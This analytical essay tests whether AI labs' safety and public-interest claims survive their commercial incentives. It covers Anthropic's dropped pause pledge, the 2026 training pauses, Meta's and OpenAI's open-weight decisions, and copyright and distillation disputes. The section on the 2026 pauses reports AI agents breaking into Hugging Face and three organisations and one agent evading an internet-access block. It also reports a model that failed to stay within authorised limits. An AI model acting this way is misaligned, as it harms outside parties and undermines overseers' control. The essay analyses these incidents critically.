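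The timing doesn't suggest that Anthropic suddenly gave in to pressure. Karnofsky began pushing for the rewrite in February 2025, so neither the Pentagon's later ultimatum nor the $30 billion funding round in the same month as the ultimatum can have started it. The policy had also always warned that Anthropic might revise key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones, and that advance warning deserves weight.

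But Anthropic gave up the pledge before the condition applied, because it expected that keeping the pledge would later put it at a disadvantage. When it described a careful lab pausing while careless ones overtook it, it wrote that "this situation has not yet arisen".

Using an exception at the time would also have been much more embarrassing than under the new policy. Karnofsky had helped METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, develop the idea of these policies in 2023. METR proposed then that a company using such an exception should say publicly that its work was no longer safe. Karnofsky now thinks that language was too strong. Under the new policy, if Anthropic went ahead with a high-risk model, it would still have to disclose its reasoning in a risk report and compare its safeguards with its competitors'.

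### OpenAI's clause about rivals

OpenAI had already said in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

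On paper, OpenAI's policy is stricter than Anthropic's new one. OpenAI's requirements stay in force until a rival does something specific, whereas Anthropic's commitments to delay apply only when it has evidence that its rivals are careful or far behind. The conditions also make OpenAI's exception awkward to use, as a scope condition should.

However, a company that interprets its own rules may not need an exception. In February 2026, OpenAI classified GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, as highly capable in cybersecurity. Gallagher reports that this should have triggered safeguards against the model acting on goals of its own. OpenAI replied that the wording of its rules was ambiguous and that it had meant the safeguards only for models that could also work alone for long periods. Two outside critics who read the text did not find it ambiguous.

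### The pauses of 2026

Karnofsky wrote in February that he didn't expect any frontier company to pause or slow down significantly because of such a policy. Within seven months, Anthropic and OpenAI had paused some of their training, though they did so in response to incidents.

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages, though OpenAI believed they were isolated from one another, and that about 700 had joined the attack. On August 18, OpenAI said it had paused some reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, for two weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It also held back its largest planned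 run until August 28, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). On September 3, it began rolling out its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, so the pause doesn't seem to have delayed it much in the market.

Anthropic also had problems. On July 30, it disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). A month later, Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

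OpenAI's next pause was broader. On September 20, an agent in training got around a block on internet access and consulted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and then said it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. Days later, Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) reported that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which didn't reliably stay within its authorised limits in tests.

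### What the incidents would have forced anyway

The labs may have stopped the process that failed out of concern for safety, but they also had commercial reasons to avoid another incident. Their agents had attacked outsiders, who could sue, and business customers are unlikely to buy an agent that breaks into other companies. Almost any lab would have stopped the process, at least briefly.

The law was a weaker source of pressure. California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation is trivial for companies of this size, and President Trump opposed slowing down. But Senator Josh Hawley had opened an investigation of OpenAI, the Federal Trade Commission was looking into several labs, and the Commerce Department had shown in June that it could cut a model off from foreign customers. A lab that expected another incident to bring harsher rules would have had a reason to prevent it.

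The useful evidence is therefore what the labs did beyond the minimum. In August, Anthropic paused for weeks although its policy didn't clearly require any delay. In September, OpenAI could have fixed the faulty block and restarted one run, but it stopped work across its most capable models. Its shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is probably the strongest case, because the problem appeared in internal tests and the company gave up a planned product. It could have tried a restricted release, as it had with Astra. But OpenAI may also have had a commercial reason to shelve the model, since one that ignores its instructions is a defective product.

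These pauses also weaken the claim that a lab can't slow down alone. They lasted only a few weeks, while the pause Anthropic feared might have lasted years, but they show that a lab can slow down somewhat without dropping out of the race.

### Amodei's call to slow down

On September 12, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the industry had to slow the improvement of its models so that safety work could keep up. His reasons were that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and that the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a more capable swarm of badly behaved agents might do.

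He proposed three steps. Labs would give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, companies in democratic countries would agree on standards and limits to the rate of progress, and governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first, and Amodei wrote in November that work with the evaluators had begun. This commitment is meaningful because people who work inside a lab can see whether it keeps its promises, but it doesn't oblige Anthropic to train any model more slowly.

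The other two steps are collective principles, like Anthropic's wish for a rule against Gulf investment. The reasoning is stronger here because a slowdown is meant to give everyone more time, which one lab can't do alone. Amodei also made it a condition from the outset that a slowdown mustn't let China overtake the United States and its allies, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

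An agreed limit would also benefit whoever is in the lead. Amodei wrote that coordination would give labs time without "sacrificing commercial advantage", and Alberto Romero observed in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Anthropic and OpenAI dominated the frontier by then. Altman and Musk quickly backed Amodei's essay, and Altman promised to match the commitment on evaluators, but Trump rejected a slowdown. Amodei risked little by calling for one if he expected Trump to reject it.

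Some readers took the essay for marketing because Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* noted the tension between the warning and the draft prospectus. But telling future shareholders that the company's main product should improve more slowly is unlikely to attract them, so the timing is weak evidence either way.

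Amodei thinks the 2023 calls for a pause "made little sense" because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. Anthropic wrote in 2023 about needing large models, so he didn't invent this argument afterwards. It wasn't clearly self-serving either, since a halt at the level of GPT-4 would have let Anthropic catch up with OpenAI. But next year's models will always be better research material than this year's, so the argument could postpone a slowdown indefinitely, and it is to Amodei's credit that he stopped using it.

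His new position also makes the frontier argument harder to defend. He now thinks that an extra year or two could "greatly reduce" the risk, which makes acceleration more harmful. If a year of preparation cut the risk in the earlier example by half instead of a third, the lab could bring powerful AI forward by only 2.4 months before it did more harm than good. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's race to the top also draws others into a race to superintelligence, and that this is a bad trade if even the "top" isn't safe enough.

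In the November essay, Amodei set out principles for legislation, including speed limits, and wrote that Anthropic had taken first steps towards following them voluntarily. He also wrote that if the company came to believe AI couldn't be built safely, "we would stop". In 2023 he had in effect made a similar promise, which still needs a description of the evidence that would change his mind.

### Scoring 2026

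The principle to score is that safety comes before a lab's position at the frontier. The 60% and 10% rates from the worked calculation don't suit the pauses, because a principled lab would nearly always pause after an incident and even a lab guided by its incentives often would. The rates below are guesses that allow for this.

| Decision | Principled lab would do it | Incentive-guided lab would do it | Odds |
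|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic drops the pledge to pause, February | 40% | 90% | 2.3 to 1 for the incentive |
| Anthropic pauses some training, summer | 90% | 60% | 1.5 to 1 for the principle |
| Anthropic invites embedded evaluators, September | 60% | 30% | 2 to 1 for the principle |
| OpenAI pauses some training, August | 90% | 70% | 1.3 to 1 for the principle |
| OpenAI pauses more broadly, September | 90% | 60% | 1.5 to 1 for the principle |
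| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, September | 90% | 45% | 2 to 1 for the principle |

Anthropic's three decisions together favour the principle by only 1.3 to 1, or 3 to 1 if the old warning about revising commitments excuses the February change. OpenAI's three decisions would favour it by 3.9 to 1 if they were independent, but all three came from the discovery that its agents didn't stay where it put them. Counting them as one decision reduces the ratio to about 2 to 1.

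None of these decisions shows how a lab would act if it had suffered no incident and was level with a careless rival. The frontier argument weighs most against caution in that situation, and Anthropic no longer promises to wait when it arises.

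## Open models at Meta and OpenAI

Labs also cite safety when they decide whether outsiders may download their models. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. When a lab releases the weights, people can download the model, modify it and run it on their own machines, whereas a closed model stays on the lab's servers. Companies often call open-weight models "open source", although stricter definitions of that term also require information about the training data.

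Meta became known in AI for its open models and then began keeping its best ones closed. OpenAI kept its language models closed for years and then released two open ones. Both companies appealed to the public good before and after these changes.

### Zuckerberg's case in 2024

In July 2024, Meta released Llama 3.1, which it presented as the first open model to match the best closed ones. In an accompanying letter, "Open Source AI is the Path Forward", chief executive Mark Zuckerberg argued that open models would spread the benefits of AI and stop power from collecting in a few companies. He also argued that they would be safer, because many people could inspect them and large institutions could use them to keep smaller bad actors in check. He didn't think closing American models would keep them from China, since spies could steal weights that fit on a thumb drive.

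A separate part of the letter explained what Meta would gain. Apple's rules had long limited what Meta's apps could do on the iPhone, and Zuckerberg didn't want to depend on a competitor's closed system again. He expected Llama to improve as others built tools for it. He also thought competition was moving so fast that releasing one model wouldn't give away much of an advantage. He wrote that "selling access to AI models isn't our business model", so giving Llama away didn't undercut Meta's revenue.

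The Star's *Mark Zuckerberg, AI's 'open source' evangelist* (2024) reported a less flattering theory, that Meta had come late to AI and wanted to disrupt the field with a free model. Zuckerberg didn't give this as a reason, but it follows from the ones he gave, since a free model hurts companies whose business is selling access. Llama's licence also required any company with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta's permission, so the largest rivals couldn't use the model freely.

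Zuckerberg had already limited his commitment in April 2024, when he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that Meta hadn't promised to release everything and wouldn't release a model whose new abilities made doing so irresponsible. In February 2025, Meta published a framework under which it would hold back any model it judged to be high-risk until it had reduced the danger. These limits count in Meta's favour because it stated them while it was still releasing its best models.

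### How Meta closed its best models

Llama 4 disappointed many developers in April 2025, and Zuckerberg set up a new lab under Alexandr Wang, co-founder of the data company Scale AI. In Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, a letter dated July 30, 2025, Zuckerberg still wanted to share the benefits of AI "as broadly as possible" but wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*, took this as a sign that the company might release less.

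On a call with investors the same day, Zuckerberg said his thinking hadn't changed much. He mentioned the safety of very advanced models, but also wondered whether sharing models too big for most people to run would mainly help competitors.

Meta released Muse Spark, the new lab's first model, on April 8, 2026, and kept its weights closed. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) gave no reason for this, though it reported that the model's risks were within safe margins "given its deployment context", which at the time meant mostly Meta's own apps. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) reported that Zuckerberg promised the Muse family would include open models too.

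Observer's *Alexandr Wang Defends Meta’s Muse Spark as an ‘Appetizer’* (2026) reported that Muse Spark had set off internal alerts during development, including some about biological risks. Wang gave this as a reason in June, saying that such risks were "much harder" to control in an open model.

On August 10, Meta released the weights of Muse Glimmer, a much smaller model that can run on a personal computer with one graphics card. In an essay published the same day, *The Future is for Everyone*, Zuckerberg asked the US government to reduce the "additional friction" that he said American open models faced, especially restrictions on their training data. He also wrote that the "most dangerous scenario" would be leading labs training powerful models and "keeping them for themselves".

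In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI* (2026), Matt Lane of the digital rights group Fight for the Future agreed that open models matter but said that only Meta would benefit if everyone used Meta's models.

Two months later, on October 12, Meta launched two stronger models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, and kept both closed. Developers pay roughly $4 per million tokens (pieces of text) they send to Muse Wonder and $20 per million it generates, according to ABC Money's *Meta Muse Wonder models launch to challenge OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Three days later, Meta released Muse Spark Open, an open-weight version of Muse Spark.

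Zuckerberg could reply that Meta doesn't keep Muse Wonder for itself, since anyone can pay to use it. But anyone can also pay to use most models from OpenAI and Anthropic, so his warning would then hardly apply to the rivals he was presumably criticising.

### Which reasons changed

| Zuckerberg's reason in 2024 | By October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Open models are safer because many people can inspect them | He still argues this |
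| Openness keeps power from concentrating | He argues this more strongly |
| Selling access isn't Meta's business | Meta sells access and subscriptions |
| Releasing a model gives away little advantage | He calls even a two-month lead "incredibly valuable" |
| Openness avoids dependence on a rival | Less pressing, as Meta has a strong closed model |

Meta's public reasons for releasing open models still held when its commercial reasons weakened, but its policy followed the commercial ones. The public reasons had even grown stronger. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the site defended itself with a Chinese open model because closed models restrict cybersecurity work, according to The Straits Times' *Meta launches new AI model as CEO Mark Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026).

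Zuckerberg observed in both texts that AI companies quickly catch up with one another. In 2024, he concluded that a company loses little by giving a model away, and in 2026 that it loses a lot by delaying one. The second conclusion was about American labs losing ground to foreign ones, so he didn't strictly contradict himself. Still, his reasoning resembles that of Kunda's subjects, who could use what they knew to support whichever conclusion suited them.

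Meta's capital spending was also due to rise from $72.2 billion in 2025 to between $125 billion and $145 billion in 2026, and the company wanted income besides advertising. The Nightly's *What you need to know from Mark Zuckerberg’s 6500-word vision* describes the new lab's models as ones Meta could keep proprietary and charge for. Business Standard's *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* attributes the change of strategy to Llama 4's poor reception. Both explanations may be right, since a company whose free model was poorly received has less to lose by abandoning the approach.

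Zuckerberg was less open about Meta's interests in his 2026 essay than he had been in 2024. According to PPC Land's *Zuckerberg's 6,500-word AI letter never mentions advertising once*, the essay leaves out advertising, which brings in most of Meta's money. It also has no equivalent of the 2024 passage on what Meta stood to gain.

### OpenAI's move in the other direction

When OpenAI's founders announced the nonprofit in 2015, they cited almost nothing but public benefit. They said it would be free of the need to make money and would encourage its researchers to publish. In January 2016, co-founder Ilya Sutskever wrote to colleagues that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building powerful AI, because an unscrupulous group might use the science to build something unsafe. He added that sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being "for recruitment purposes". Musk,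 then a co-founder and funder, replied "Yup". OpenAI released the email in 2024 to defend itself against Musk's lawsuit.

Outsiders seldom see this kind of evidence. It shows that the founders had set a limit on openness and had a self-interested reason for it, but announced neither. It doesn't quite prove that the public benefits were a pretext, because the founders may also have believed in them.

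In 2019, OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 for nine months because it feared misuse. It sold access to the next one, GPT-3, without releasing the weights. When it launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it also withheld the model's size, training data and methods, citing both the "competitive landscape" and safety. Sutskever told The Verge that competition was the more important reason at that point, though he expected safety to overtake it. He called OpenAI's earlier openness a mistake and thought that within a few years everyone would find it obvious that releasing powerful AI openly was unwise.

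Instead, in January 2025, DeepSeek released the weights of R1, which rivalled OpenAI's best reasoning models. Eleven days later, Altman wrote in a question session on Reddit that he personally thought OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" and needed a different approach to open models. He added that not all his colleagues agreed and that it wasn't the company's top priority. (OpenAI also suspected DeepSeek of copying its models' answers.)

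OpenAI had business reasons to reconsider. Hindustan Times' *China's Lead in Open-Source AI Jolts Washington and Silicon Valley* describes a large Singaporean bank that had built about 30 internal tools on open models, including two Chinese ones. OpenAI had no current open model to offer a customer like that until August 5, 2025, when it released gpt-oss in two sizes. Altman said he was glad that people could build on open AI made in the United States and based on democratic values.

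OpenAI did address the danger of misuse for these two models. Before the release, its researchers trained the larger one to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, as an attacker might. The resulting model didn't reach the level that OpenAI's safety policy calls "High", and it did worse than o3, one of OpenAI's closed models. Compared with other open models, it offered at most a small gain in biology. OpenAI had also postponed the release that summer for more safety tests, and Altman pointed out that the company couldn't take the weights back once they were out.

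But OpenAI never really answered Sutskever's broader claim that releasing powerful AI is unwise. Sutskever had left in 2024. Altman's remark about history implied that the old policy had been wrong, but the tests showed only that two models were safe enough. OpenAI launched GPT-5 two days after gpt-oss and kept it closed, so in practice the company still followed the 2023 policy for its best models.

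### How declared self-interest affects the test

A change of policy is less suspicious if the lab had already named the interest behind the original policy. If a lab cites only public benefits for openness, then closes its models once selling access becomes profitable, that is an ordinary breach. At the rates from the worked calculation, such a breach favours the incentive explanation by 2.25 to 1.

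If the lab had said from the start that openness also suited its business, it would be quite likely to close its models once that reason had gone, even if it was sincere. If that likelihood is 70% instead of the usual 40%, closing the models favours a hidden incentive by only 1.3 to 1. The 70% is a guess, but any figure above 40% weakens the evidence.

Meta's decision was still commercial, but Zuckerberg had told people about the commercial motive, so the change reveals less about how he reasons. A developer deciding in 2024 whether to build a product on Llama should have given more weight to the sentence about Meta's business model than to the paragraphs about safety.

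Meta deserves only part of this credit. Zuckerberg presented the public benefits as separate reasons, so they should still have counted for something after the business changed. When Meta closed Muse Spark, Wang cited safety and did not mention revenue.

OpenAI's two changes differ in the same way. The founders had publicly given only high-minded reasons for openness, so closing the models later was fairly strong evidence of a hidden interest, and the 2016 email confirmed that there was one. By 2023, though, OpenAI had named competition as a reason for secrecy, so a policy change was predictable when DeepSeek changed the competition.

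A lab could abuse declarations of self-interest by adding "this is also good for us" to every announcement, so a declaration should count only if it is specific enough for outsiders to predict when the policy would change. Zuckerberg's sentence about selling access is specific enough, but Friar's remark that OpenAI needs a strong business model would fit almost any decision.

### Whether stronger models justify more caution

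Meta's best defence is that the models of 2026 are far more dangerous than Llama 3.1 was. OpenAI could stop its agents after the attack on Hugging Face because they were running under its control, but nobody can pause a model that thousands of people have downloaded. Outsiders can also remove a downloaded model's safeguards. In 2023, Simon Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2 models for less than $200 each. On this view, Zuckerberg is applying the limit he described in 2024.

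The defence would be stronger if Meta published tests showing that its closed models cross a danger threshold and its open ones don't, even after attempts to train away their safeguards. OpenAI included such attempts in its published tests of gpt-oss. Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China's AI dominance* (2026) reports that Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training because people can modify open models, and that Meta said the model met its release criteria. That is reassuring only if the criteria cover modified versions.

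A cautious lab would also decide whether to open a model based on how dangerous it is, not on its rank among the lab's models. TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* paraphrases Wang as saying that Meta generally doesn't open its most advanced technology, for reasons of security and performance. That rule is based on rank, and although Muse Spark was too risky to open in June, Meta opened a version of it in October, three days after it had a better model to sell.

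This too has an innocent explanation. Meta had four more months to work on safeguards, and the danger a release adds depends on what is already available. Lambert (2026) estimates in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* that without Muse Spark Open and another new American model, more than 20 Chinese open models would be better than the best Western one. Releasing a model that trails several free ones gives criminals little they couldn't already get.

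A model that trails several free ones is also hard to charge for, so a lab would have reason to open it at about the same time whether it worried about danger or revenue. A lab worried mainly about danger could open a model that sells well but is fairly harmless, such as one that is excellent at bookkeeping and knows little biology, while a lab worried mainly about revenue would keep it closed.

*Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) notes that the European AI Act's exemption for open models doesn't cover frontier models, so Meta also has a legal reason to open its smaller models that doesn't apply to its largest ones.

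Zuckerberg's remarks on biology also fit poorly with Wang's. In the August essay, he wrote that there were few precedents for judging the risk and that Meta and others should adjust "if we begin to see harmful examples emerge". That is a strange standard for open models, because the weights would already be public by then, though it might work for a closed model, which a lab can restrict after the first incident.

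He promised in the same essay that Meta's independent directors would approve the safety criteria for releases and review whether each model meets them. If they ever blocked a model that Meta could have sold, that would be good evidence of caution. ETV Bharat's *Muse Wonder* (2026) reports that Zuckerberg also says Meta delayed its Muse agent for several months to work on safety and security. If so, Meta probably gave up some revenue, but it runs that product itself, so the delay is weak evidence of how it decides which weights to release.

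## Fair use and the copying of model outputs

Rivals can learn from a model even if its weights are closed, by sending it questions and training their own model on the answers. OpenAI and Anthropic have accused Chinese labs of doing this. Yet both companies trained their own models on books and articles without asking the owners, and they defend that as lawful and good for society. So we can test whether they apply the principle that anyone may learn from published work to their rivals as well as to themselves.

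### Two ways of learning from others

A language model learns from text by predicting the next word, comparing its prediction with the real word and adjusting its weights slightly, over as many as tens of trillions of words. The lab has to copy the text first, and copying a copyrighted work normally requires the owner's permission. American law makes an exception for "fair use", which judges assess by weighing the purpose of the use, the kind of work, how much of it the user copied, and the effect on the market for the original. Lawyers call a use transformative if it gives the material a new purpose, and such a use is more likely to be fair.

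Distillation, or training on another model's answers, passes on some of that model's abilities at a much lower cost. Labs routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but distilling someone else's model is disputed.

### The labs as learners

OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) is the fullest statement of the argument for learning without permission. Its lawyers filed it on September 4 in a lawsuit by authors including John Grisham and George R.R. Martin. They argue that OpenAI used books to extract patterns of language, which nobody owns, and not to show the books to readers. They add that fair use needs no licence, so the plaintiffs can't count missing licence fees as a loss. They also argue that copyright law doesn't recognise competition from new AI-written books as a harm, as long as those books don't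 copy the plaintiffs' expression.

The evidence that ChatGPT rarely repeats the books is strong. OpenAI's expert searched a sample of 20 million conversations, which OpenAI had earlier fought to withhold on privacy grounds, and found 14 passages from the authors' books, nearly all 32 words or shorter. The authors' expert used more than 5.3 million prompts to try to force the models to recite the books. The longest passage he got was 1,899 words of *A Game of Thrones*, about 0.6% of the novel.

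OpenAI's fair use argument is weaker when it comes to how it got the books. It acknowledges that it trained GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on books from Library Genesis, a website that distributes pirated copies. Its lawyers say the downloading was part of a single transformative use and shouldn't be judged separately. They cite a ruling that let Google scan millions of books for a search tool, although Google had borrowed its copies from libraries.

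In a second brief filed the same day, against the New York Times and other news publishers, OpenAI wrote that "nobody owns facts". OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, a web page for the general public, describes fair use as a matter of "facts and knowledge belonging to everyone, for the benefit of everyone". The Trump administration supports OpenAI in the case. A Times spokesperson replied that AI companies "simply need to pay fairly", according to Boston 25 News' *Trump administration backs OpenAI in New York Times' copyright case*.

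OpenAI had a financial interest in defending the free use of knowledge in this case. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reported in early November that the publishers' claims covered 10.8 million works and that the judge hadn't yet ruled. American law usually sets minimum damages of $750 per work, so OpenAI could owe at least $8.1 billion if every work qualified and the publishers won on all of them.

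Anthropic made much the same argument when three authors sued it in 2024. In June 2025, Judge William Alsup agreed that training Claude on books was fair use and called it "spectacularly" transformative. He compared the authors' fear of competition from Claude to complaining that schools teach children to write well. But he ruled that it was not fair use for Anthropic to download more than seven million pirated copies to build what its documents called a "general purpose library".

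Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or roughly $3,000 for each of about 500,000 works, according to The Epoch Times (2025). It also agreed to destroy the pirated files. The settlement covers only past conduct and doesn't license future training. Alsup gave it preliminary approval in September 2025.

Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in a similar case. He shared OpenAI's view that courts should judge downloading by its final purpose. But he suggested that authors with better evidence might win by showing that AI-written works were flooding their market, an idea Alsup had rejected.

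### The labs as sources

OpenAI complained about DeepSeek in January 2025, days after DeepSeek released R1. It was reviewing signs that DeepSeek "may have inappropriately distilled our models", according to Axios' *OpenAI says DeepSeek may have "inappropriately" used its models' output* (2025). Critics noticed the reversal immediately, and 404 Media ran the headline *OpenAI Furious DeepSeek Might Have Stolen All the Data OpenAI Stole*.

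On February 12, 2026, OpenAI sent a memo to a congressional committee accusing DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American labs' work, according to The News' *OpenAI warns US lawmakers over DeepSeek AI threat*. In its lawsuit against OpenAI, The New York Times had likewise accused the company of seeking to "free-ride" on the newspaper's investment in journalism.

Eleven days after OpenAI's memo, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gave much more detail. Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, including over 13 million by MiniMax and about 150,000 by DeepSeek. It said it had identified the labs from technical records and that other companies had in some cases seen the same activity, but outsiders can't check most of these claims.

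Neither complaint is really about copyright. Winston & Strawn's *Is AI Distillation by DeepSeek IP Theft* (2025) points out that OpenAI's terms give customers ownership of the answers they receive, so OpenAI probably has no copyright in them. OpenAI's stronger claim is for breach of contract. It can therefore say without contradicting itself that the law allows its own training and forbids DeepSeek's.

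### Swapping the roles

But OpenAI also presents its position as a principle about who should benefit from knowledge, and a principle has to apply to others too. One way to test it is to ask whether OpenAI's arguments would also justify training another model on OpenAI's outputs.

| OpenAI to authors and publishers | A distiller to OpenAI |
|---|---|
| We wanted the patterns in your text, not the text itself | We wanted the patterns in your answers |
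| New works that don't copy yours aren't a legal harm | Our model writes its own answers |
| A fair use needs no licence | Then we don't need your permission either |
| A billion people benefit from the result | People who can't afford your prices benefit from ours |

The fair use arguments apply quite well to distillation. OpenAI can consistently reject them when DeepSeek makes them only if distillation is different in some relevant way. The labs and their supporters have proposed several differences. For each, we can ask whether the lab stated it before needing it and whether it would also count against the lab.

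### Broken contracts

OpenAI's terms have forbidden customers to use its answers to develop competing models since at least 2023, well before the dispute with DeepSeek. Anthropic also adopted a similar rule early. Customers accept these terms when they open an account, while someone who buys a novel doesn't sign anything, so the contract is a real difference between copying a model's outputs and copying a book.

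Some of the evidence also counts against the labs. *News Outlet Challenges AI Developers* reported that the Times changed its terms in 2023 to forbid AI training. The change came before its lawsuit but after OpenAI had trained several of the models at issue. In April 2024, the Times reported that OpenAI had transcribed more than a million hours of YouTube videos to train GPT-4, even though YouTube's rules restrict such uses. Reddit sued Anthropic in June 2025, alleging that Anthropic's software kept collecting posts in breach of the site's rules after the company said it had stopped. Reddit's claims are unproven, and whether a website's terms bind a visitor who never clicked "agree" is a difficult legal question.

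OpenAI's terms also forbid customers from extracting answers "automatically or programmatically", but OpenAI gathered much of its own training text by automatically copying web pages. Its lawyers defend this practice by arguing that search engines have used the same method for decades.

OpenAI's best reply to the charge of inconsistency is that it lets publishers opt out of training. In January 2024, a year before its complaint about DeepSeek, OpenAI wrote that training was fair use but that it offered an opt-out "because it's the right thing to do". On that principle, OpenAI may also refuse to let competitors train on its outputs, as it does in its terms. This principle is more consistent than "knowledge belongs to everyone". However, writers whose books were on Library Genesis had no way to opt out, and publishers who opted out later couldn't remove their articles from models OpenAI had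 already trained.

The contract also explains only why the distiller was wrong to break it. OpenAI chose to include that term, and a company that thought everyone should be free to learn from published work could have left it out.

OpenAI might answer that ChatGPT's replies aren't published, since it writes each one for a single customer. The distinction is fair, but a newspaper that sells articles only to subscribers could make a similar claim. OpenAI's argument also implies that anyone may train on the many chatbot answers that users have posted online.

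### False accounts and pirated books

People can object to fraud without having said in advance that it is wrong. Anthropic described resellers who ran networks of fake accounts, one with more than 20,000 at once, so that banning one account made little difference. If this is accurate, most people would condemn it whatever they thought of copyright.

Neither lab has had to answer an accusation like that over its training data, but using a pirate library has a similar effect, because the owner loses the chance to refuse or ask for payment. Anthropic mentions that some of DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods, so the distillers may even have paid more than the labs did.

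According to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft director called AI scraping 'the largest theft of labor'*, court filings unsealed in September 2026 show that an OpenAI researcher told Greg Brockman, the company's president, about a "hack to get around nytimes paywall", and that Brockman replied "ah nice". The exchange isn't evidence that OpenAI gathered training data this way, but Brockman doesn't seem to have been bothered by the workaround.

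OpenAI's lawyers argue that a transformative purpose excuses downloading from a pirate site. If so, it is hard to see why the same purpose wouldn't excuse using a false account. OpenAI could say that deceiving a seller is worse than using stolen copies, but the law usually punishes both thieves and people who buy stolen goods.

Anthropic can now rely on the distinction with a better conscience. Before the ruling, it began buying and scanning printed books, which Alsup held was lawful. It has also agreed to pay for the pirated copies, but only after losing in court on that point. Since then, it has been able to say that a lab may learn from what it obtained honestly, and that the Chinese labs didn't obtain Claude's answers honestly.

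### Safeguards

Anthropic says that models built by illicit distillation probably won't keep the safeguards that stop people from using Claude to develop biological weapons or attack computer systems. A White House memo in April 2026 made a similar point, according to ASIS International. This is a good reason to worry about distillation, and labs can raise it without being inconsistent, because training a model on a novel doesn't remove safeguards of this kind.

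The labs seem to have adopted this reason late, though. OpenAI's January 2025 statements were about its intellectual property and American technology. When Anthropic banned Chinese-owned customers that September, it mentioned distillation as a way they could compete.

Safety is also too narrow a reason to explain the rule. It may justify a ban on distilling dangerous abilities, but the labs' terms forbid anyone to train a competing model on their answers, even a careful American company that adds stronger safeguards than theirs. And an unprotected model that a Chinese lab trained without distillation would be just as dangerous.

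### National security

OpenAI raised national security from the start. In a January 2025 statement quoted in Windows Central's *OpenAI accuses DeepSeek of using data without permission*, it warned of "adversaries and competitors" trying to take American technology. Anthropic had cited the risk from Chinese-controlled companies months before its complaint about distillation. It now adds that distillation undermines American limits on chip exports, because Chinese labs can copy abilities they would otherwise need more chips to develop.

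Anthropic also cites distillation to defend those limits against critics. It says people wrongly take the Chinese labs' fast progress as evidence that export controls don't work, when much of that progress comes from American models. Its own figures only partly support this. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were less than 1% of the total Anthropic found and seem too few to explain much of the lab's success, though DeepSeek may have taken more from OpenAI.

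National security is used to defend American labs both when they take other people's work and when they stop others from taking theirs. In 2025, Lehane told the White House that America would lose the AI race if copyright kept data from its developers. The Justice Department now says that the creative benefits of training often overlap with national security interests.

Someone who mainly wants America to stay ahead can consistently hold both views. But their principle is then that American labs may learn from everyone, not that knowledge belongs to everyone. That principle also gives no reason to stop a French or Canadian company from distilling.

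### Direct substitution

A distilled chatbot can replace the chatbot it learned from, but few people would read a ChatGPT summary of a thriller instead of the thriller itself. The effect on the market for the original was part of fair use law long before either dispute, so the labs can't have invented this distinction for these disputes.

It works fairly well for novels. OpenAI's economist compared more than 100 of the authors' books with books that OpenAI hadn't trained on and found no significant difference in sales trends. The authors offered no sales analysis of their own. But they are mostly bestselling writers with loyal readers, so the result is weak evidence about less famous ones.

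News is a harder case, because people often ask a chatbot for facts they would otherwise get from an article. Arab News' *OpenAI, Microsoft executives' quotes on AI training threaten copyright defense* reports that Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, called OpenAI's products "largely substitutive" for publishers and an "existential threat" to them. Microsoft is a defendant in the same case, and users of its Copilot chatbot clicked through to the Times and the Daily News 83% to 93% less often than users of Bing search, according to Digiday's *Paywall violation 'eviscerates' fair use defense*.

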